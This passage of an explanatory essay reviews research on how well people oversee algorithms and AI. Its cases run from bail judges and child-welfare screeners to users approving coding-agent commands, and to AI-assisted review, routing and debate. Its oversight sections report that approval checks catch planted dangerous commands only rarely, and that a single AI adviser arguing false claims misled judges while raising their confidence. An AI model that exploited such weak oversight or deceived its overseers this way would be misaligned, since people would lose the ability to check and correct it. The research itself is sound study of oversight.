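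### What the policies assumed

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined the assumption behind such rules before the AI Act became law. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and sorted them by the role they set out for people.

| What the policy emphasises | Number of documents | Green's main objection |
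|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Most high-stakes government systems already involve a person, and a token one is enough to comply. |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations. |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document gives a standard for deciding what is meaningful. |

All three approaches assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence for this, and that those that discussed research usually raised doubts about it, particularly that people rely too much on algorithms. Most of the research Green reviewed supported these doubts. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

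Green also argues that these policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing because they could use discretion. If judges can't correct the score's mistakes, their discretion protects the agency and the vendor from criticism but does little for the defendant. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

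The evidence from courts was weaker than Green's conclusion suggests. Several studies had found that American judges often jailed defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. This shows that the judges were stricter than the algorithm, but they could still have been better at telling which defendants were risky. Later studies have tried to separate judges' strictness from their ability to judge risk.

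### Judges and bail algorithms

Field studies can follow professionals through years of real cases, where their decisions have consequences and they may have aims that a researcher would not think to include in an experiment. But researchers don't plant the errors as they can in an experiment, so they don't know the right answers. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, researchers can't learn whether that person would have returned to court. They can observe this outcome only for defendants whom judges released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

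In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

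To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who jails one of those 83 must release someone with a higher score instead, which reduces misconduct only if the higher-scoring defendant is actually the safer of the two.

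The algorithm's 83 include some people whom the judge jailed, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and other judges released many similar people. The researchers looked at how misconduct among defendants below a given score varied with the judge's release rate, then extended that trend to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge had released everyone below that score.

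Judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges were similar to the rest in age, other demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. More experienced radiologists and programmers had caught a larger share of errors, but someone could point out the errors they missed, whereas a bail judge who jails a harmless person isn't told of the mistake.

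Both groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else in the file. To show this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the first algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so they would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual response to those inputs.

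In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to events in other cases. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges did not react this way.

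The successful minority, ten per cent of 62 judges, is about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that evidence from so few judges about why some do better is only suggestive. The estimates also depend on the random assignment of cases, without which the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The results held up under several ways of extending the trend, including one that went no further than the most lenient judge. But these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and judges who question defendants might learn more of the information the algorithm lacks.

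### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A court can also test an algorithm directly by showing judges its advice in some cases and withholding it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

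Randomisation offers a neat solution to part of the selective labels problem. Let N be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the score. Then:

share wrongly given bail = N − share released who stayed out of trouble

The researchers can observe the last term, the share of defendants who were released and behaved well, for both groups. N cancels out when they subtract one group's rate of wrongful bail from the other's. If 60% of defendants were released and behaved well when the judge saw the score, and 58% when the judge did not, the score would have reduced wrongful bail by two percentage points.

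Seeing the algorithm's score made the judge agree with its recommendation in about 75% of cases instead of 70%, but made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge did not become more selective about when to follow the algorithm.

The published counts also show that the judge rejected each kind of recommendation at about the same rate as the judges in the larger study did.

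| | Rejected advice to be strict | Rejected advice to be lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 54% | 12% |
| Dane County, judge saw the score | 48% | 11% |
| Dane County, judge did not see the score (disagreement only) | 57% | 15% |

The two studies nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about the algorithms. In Dane County, following the score automatically would probably have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judge, because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. This comparison is less certain than the one between decisions made with and without the score. The algorithm alone didn't decide any defendant's case, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance.

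The studies may have reached different results because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when deciding without the recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also suggested that the recommendations were harsher than necessary. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its designers set the cutoff in the wrong place.

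The right cutoff depends on how bad each mistake is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge over the score only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For new violent crime, the judge does better even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results mainly to illustrate their method.

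### Overrides with a different aim

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effect by comparing defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those who received the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

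Judges still often departed from the recommendations, and fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to prison got one. Overall, the scores shifted prison time from low-risk to high-risk defendants without changing the total. There was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years, which a one-day experiment could not have shown.

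Much of the disagreement was about young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so defendants under 23 got high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points.

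Many of these overrides would count as errors if measured against the algorithm's forecasts. But the judges may have predicted reoffending well and decided that other things mattered too. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A catch rate doesn't show whether that would be an improvement. The bail study avoids most of this difficulty because the law gave its judges a much narrower aim.

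Discretion also allowed judges to pursue less defensible aims. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hiring managers might do better than judges, since they meet the applicants and can later see how their choices turned out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire anyone they liked, and the researchers recorded an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating.

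The companies cared most about how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after about three months and spent the first weeks in paid training. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the companies introduced the test. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The test lengthened workers' stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

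The researchers didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences could explain the pattern. For example, a manager in an unattractive workplace might lose the best applicants to other employers and also lose staff quickly. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Comparing managers at the same location reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

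Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and the company hired in a later month. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed in the job 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. If the managers had seen something the test missed, the people they preferred should have stayed longer than those they passed over.

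Data from the six companies that measured output per hour showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Some managers probably had good reasons for particular exceptions, but on average the exceptions made hiring worse.

### The screeners who corrected a faulty score

The best-documented success comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of abuse or neglect social workers should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

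The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, often by recording zeros where a family had a history with public services. As a result, screeners saw the wrong scores for many families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Researchers could not ethically have arranged this test themselves, because it would have meant deliberately showing staff false scores for real children.

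Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the scores they were shown. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners' suspicions were usually well founded.

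They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference is modest, and there was little sign that they corrected overestimates except at the very highest scores. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged them. They may also have found it easier to notice an alarming fact that the tool had missed than to conclude that an alarming score was unfounded.

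De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the success. Screeners heard the allegation themselves, and they had the access and time to check the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to assess families from these records before the tool existed, which raises Bainbridge's question of whether later recruits would do as well. Finally, the tool gave only a score. A list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led screeners to skip the records. The study could not vary these conditions, so their relative importance is unknown.

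The result is compatible with the failures of the judges and hiring managers. The screeners in this study could see the correct data, and a wrong score was one that the tool would not have produced from that data. The judges mostly faced an algorithm that was working as intended, and they had to predict a stranger's behavior. In both settings, the overseers who did well had relevant information that the machine lacked. Those who did badly often reweighed facts that it had already taken into account, or added irrelevant ones.

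The screeners corrected individual cases but do not seem to have discovered the fault itself. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the screeners' real-time oversight was good, but someone else had to provide the systemic oversight.

### A failure that led to an inquiry

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority also used an algorithmic risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefits its staff should check by hand. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. In July 2020, the country's data protection regulator found that the model had unlawfully discriminated by treating the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. That December, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

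Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected each one. The Allegheny screeners also saw only a score, but they could use the call and the records to judge whether a child might be in danger. The Dutch officials had to guess why an application looked suspicious, and might well have treated a minor paperwork mistake as confirmation.

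The model was only part of the problem. Dutch law and the tax authority's interpretation of it could require a family to repay a whole year's benefits because of a small error, and officials pursued some groups of parents without using the model. Better-informed reviewers might have prevented some accusations, but they could not have changed the repayment rules.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

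Judges and screeners decide a limited number of cases a day, but people who work with AI agents may have to approve an action every few seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before taking steps such as running a command on their computers. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

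A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because usage data don't record which requests should have been refused. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests. A user who refused 30 harmless requests and allowed the dangerous one would approve 97%, and would look stricter than the perfect overseer.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. That is far below the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, even though the dangerous command was in plain view.

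The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of users who tire of approving requests and stop reading. But people who approve everything without reading it get through 50 requests sooner, which may explain some of the fall.

The testers were in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these permission requests with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that many users had already lost patience with the requests. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

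People treat an agent's plans differently from its commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because users know what they want, while the agent has to infer it. Users may therefore reject many plans because they prefer something else, rather than because they found a mistake. Similarly, most of the interventions in Shakiba and Chaffey's student journals concerned output that didn't suit the project.

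Experience changes how people oversee agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. In the study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

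One explanation is that experienced users move from being in the loop to being on it, which means they stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that they don't simply stop paying attention. But users who haven't approved actions in advance have more reason to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default setting to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. Selection may also play a part, because people who had bad experiences with the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, and those who remained were more satisfied and trusting.

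Human review sometimes stops an agent from doing damage. In a 2026 incident report, Britain's AI Security Institute described a case in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because an action that a person refuses usually leaves no damage to investigate. A failure as large as the Dutch one produces an inquiry and thousands of pages of evidence, so public incident records probably make oversight look worse than it is. Approval logs can make it look better than it is, because they don't distinguish careless approvals from careful ones.

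In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. People who see fewer requests may read each one more carefully, as they seem to do with plans, but they will also have had less practice at recognising dangerous commands.

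## Can AI assistance make people better overseers?

If people can't reliably check an AI's work unaided, another AI might help them. For example, it might help a Nevada referee decide whether a draft ruling is right. Researchers have studied three ways of involving a second AI.

An AI assistant could help the referee directly by reading the draft and the hearing record, then listing suspected mistakes, finding relevant passages or suggesting its own ruling. The referee would still judge every draft.

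Routing would divide the drafts between the AI and the referee. The AI would give each draft a verdict and a confidence score for that verdict. The agency would accept the verdict if the score was above some threshold, and send the other drafts to the referee.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate. One AI would argue that the draft is right and another that it is wrong. They would attack each other's claims for a fixed number of rounds, and the referee would then pick a winner.

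Each arrangement could improve the referee's judgement without achieving complementarity, because the agency might still do better by simply accepting the AI's verdicts.

### AI critics of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early success from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in Python code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell whether a critique had found a bug they had just planted. The researchers used RLHF to train the critic on those rankings.

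For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

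CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints, a trade-off that human reviewers face too.

When contractors started from the AI critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms and did little to find bugs the critic had missed.

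OpenAI has since made AI review routine. As coding agents spread, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) warned that the volume of code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI reviewer checked every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. This figure measures whether developers liked the comments, not how many bugs they and the AI caught together. Trębacz also named over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

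With coding agents, the company has gone from helping human reviewers to partly replacing them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that approves or denies actions that previously needed the user's permission.

### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied routing and assistance together in a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and they used these labels as the answer key.

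The researchers' AI checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the checker's confidence in it.

The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view on each sentence. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI. These averages alone gave no reason to involve people.

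But on 280 of the sentences, the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The gain from sending these sentences to people is:

gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy on them − AI accuracy on them)

gain = 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

In other words, people got about 30 more of these sentences right than the AI did, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

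The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. Accuracy on the uncertain sentences was therefore about 32 points lower for the AI but only about 11 points lower for the human majority. Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not nearly as hard for people.

Many errors would still go unchecked, because around 125 of the AI's about 236 mistakes were on sentences above the threshold, which no person would see. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

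### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The researchers did not state the last figure in the bottom row, but it can be calculated from the others.

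| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on 40% of the sentences routed to people, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. A verdict would have been more useful on the sentences where the AI was nearly always right, but those were not routed to people. The best form of help therefore depends on which cases reach the person.

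Showing people search results with quoted evidence was the only help that made them more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. A quotation can be relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and people who aren't shown a conclusion have to reach their own.

People followed wrong verdicts even though the interface warned them that the AI might be mistaken. In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time, but the AI's verdict and reasoning misled them about as much as before. Every form of help also made people slower.

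To test routing and evidence together, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But everyone from the earlier experiments could take part in this round, so practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%.

A later round with practised raters suggests that it does. Their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1% without help, and routing those sentences to unaided people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Showing people the evidence raised this to 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. When people saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, their individual accuracy on these sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%.

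Raters who have learned to find good evidence gain little when an AI finds it for them. As their own judgement improves, a correct AI verdict also fixes fewer of their mistakes, while an incorrect one can lead them to change more answers that were right. Jain and colleagues didn't test these explanations directly. They call complementarity a "moving target", and an organisation that introduces an AI assistant would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

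### A broader test on safety tasks

Rishub Jain also led a larger project on whether these methods work beyond fact-checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot was being deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether statements about different cultures were true. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance.

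Without help, the most common human answer was right 62.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet, working alone, was right 65.3% of the time. Their mistakes overlapped only partly:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

An "oracle" that always chose correctly between the two answers would fail only when both were wrong, so its accuracy would be 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. No router could score higher with these answers.

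The oracle figure counts people's lucky guesses, so it doesn't measure how much they knew that the AI didn't. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on half of the AI's errors. Pairing coin flips with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would therefore give an oracle accuracy of about 82.7%. Only some of the tasks were yes-or-no questions, but part of the gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is probably luck that no real router could exploit.

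Consistent patterns of disagreement are better evidence that people could improve on the AI's decisions. On one set of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted. People were evidently more willing to refuse, but they were right in 49 of these 66 disagreements.

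### How help lowered the catch rate

One kind of assistance showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short argument for each. The other used Google's Gemini to split the task into smaller questions. Gemini answered the questions on which its confidence was high and left the rest to people, who could also edit Gemini's answers.

Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's list. This is the catch rate an organisation would get if it replaced the AI's answers with people's. On the items that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Since Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and wrong on 34.7%, the two changes nearly cancel:

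change in accuracy = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 percentage points

The pattern was the same with Gemini's help. People's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right.

People who used Sonnet's list repeated more of Sonnet's mistakes, so they could correct fewer of them. The oracle accuracy fell from 78.0% to about 72%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy might wrongly conclude that the list did no harm.

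Offering several answers did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. In the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but the list also included the right one, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first. Gemini's smaller questions often left people with little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its work.

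In one example, raters had to guess which of two nearly identical chatbot replies a user had preferred. The user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three unaided raters guessed correctly. Both AI assistants treated the film question as irrelevant, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply. The raters could not see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the film question.

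Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, the unaided answers came from just 11 people, who may have been unusually good at spotting danger. The assistants also had no web search, which probably made the assistants worse at factual questions. On one fact-checking dataset, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's list than without it.

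A difference in skill between the groups would not easily explain the whole pattern, though. Less skilled raters should do worse on most items, but the assisted raters did worse when the AI was wrong and better when it was right, as they would if they followed it more often. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people verdicts with the AI's reasoning.

### Why routing fell short

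Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favour of routing. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the people and the AI alone. With all the test items pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, while an oracle would have reached 79.1%.

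One reason is that the AI's confidence was a weak guide to its errors. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the three human raters was an even weaker guide, at 64%.

A router should also take into account whether people are likely to be right, because sending them an item doesn't help otherwise. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to the cultural questions, people were right in 33 of the 50 disagreements in which one side was right. On a set of reasoning puzzles, they were right in only 11 of 28. Low confidence identified questions that were hard for the AI in both cases, but the puzzles were hard for people too.

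The AI's confident mistakes were the most serious problem. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where people were right. A rule that compared how consistent Sonnet and people were kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 cases. Across the robot and deception tasks, three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. An overseer would especially want to catch errors on these tasks.

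Jain and colleagues had easier conditions for routing. They worked on a single task, estimated confidence from up to 50 runs per sentence instead of five, and tuned their threshold on the test sentences. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on separate training items, and two of the eight datasets contributed none.

### Debate before a human judge

Debate gives the judge arguments for both answers, so the judge has no single verdict to copy. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but it did not consistently beat answering the question directly when judges had the same information as the debaters. Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, in which raters saw one AI case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". These raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly below the unaided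 group, and may have ignored the long text.

Carro and colleagues tested longer debates on scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each question offered one true and one false statement. In a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and later gave up because the technology wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

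The whole study included 507 people, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

They began below 50% because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each false statement fitted the false general belief, so only 20% of the people who held that belief chose the true statement at first, compared with 62% of the others. The researchers balanced the two groups to measure both how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. They chose topics that divided people fairly evenly, then removed some responses at random where one side was too large.

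After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, which is not clearly better than guessing. More encouragingly, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched the other way. Because more judges had started out wrong than right, we would expect 13 or 14 corrections if the 23 who switched had been a random selection of the judges. The debates therefore seem to have done more than make people doubt their first answers.

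Another 80 people talked to a single AI adviser, which they could question. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This shows what can happen when an overseer has only one source and can't tell whether it is honest, but it doesn't show that honest advice is useless.

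People who read a debate were still much less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the true statement 93% of the time before reading any debate. Anyone who could trust the AI would do better to ask it directly. Debate is meant for situations where the overseer has no good reason to trust the AI's answer, and this experiment only imitates such a situation.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges would do better than one. To study voting, they formed 72 groups of three after the experiments ended, each made up of people who had read a debate on the same question. In weighted voting, votes from more confident people counted for more.

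| Arrangement | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |

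Voting, like averaging ratings, cancels out some individual mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, which is close to what these groups achieved. Weighting the votes by confidence improved the score by only two groups out of 72, so its advantage over a simple majority could easily be due to chance.

Weighted voting often failed to correct mistakes that most of a group shared. It was right only 44% of the time in groups where most members held the false general belief, compared with 86% in the other groups. Discussion did not help either. Judges who discussed the debate were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and slightly less often after talking about it.

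Confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right here. Among people who judged alone or were about to discuss the case with others, 61% were right after the debate. Of this group, those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time. An organisation using debate could send cases to a second judge when the first is unsure, but it should check that confidence predicts accuracy on its own task, since it was a poor guide in the coding experiment.

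Debate helped AI judges less. Of five leading models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already and so had less to learn from debate, but this can't explain why some judges got worse.

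In other tests, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and those who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more copies of the same model did not reliably help, as we would expect if the copies share their mistakes.

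### Help that people can't simply copy

An AI can make people more accurate either by giving them information they lack or by leading them to copy its answers. If everyone in Shi and colleagues' study had copied Sonnet, their accuracy would have risen from 62.5% to 65.3%, but they would have caught none of its errors.

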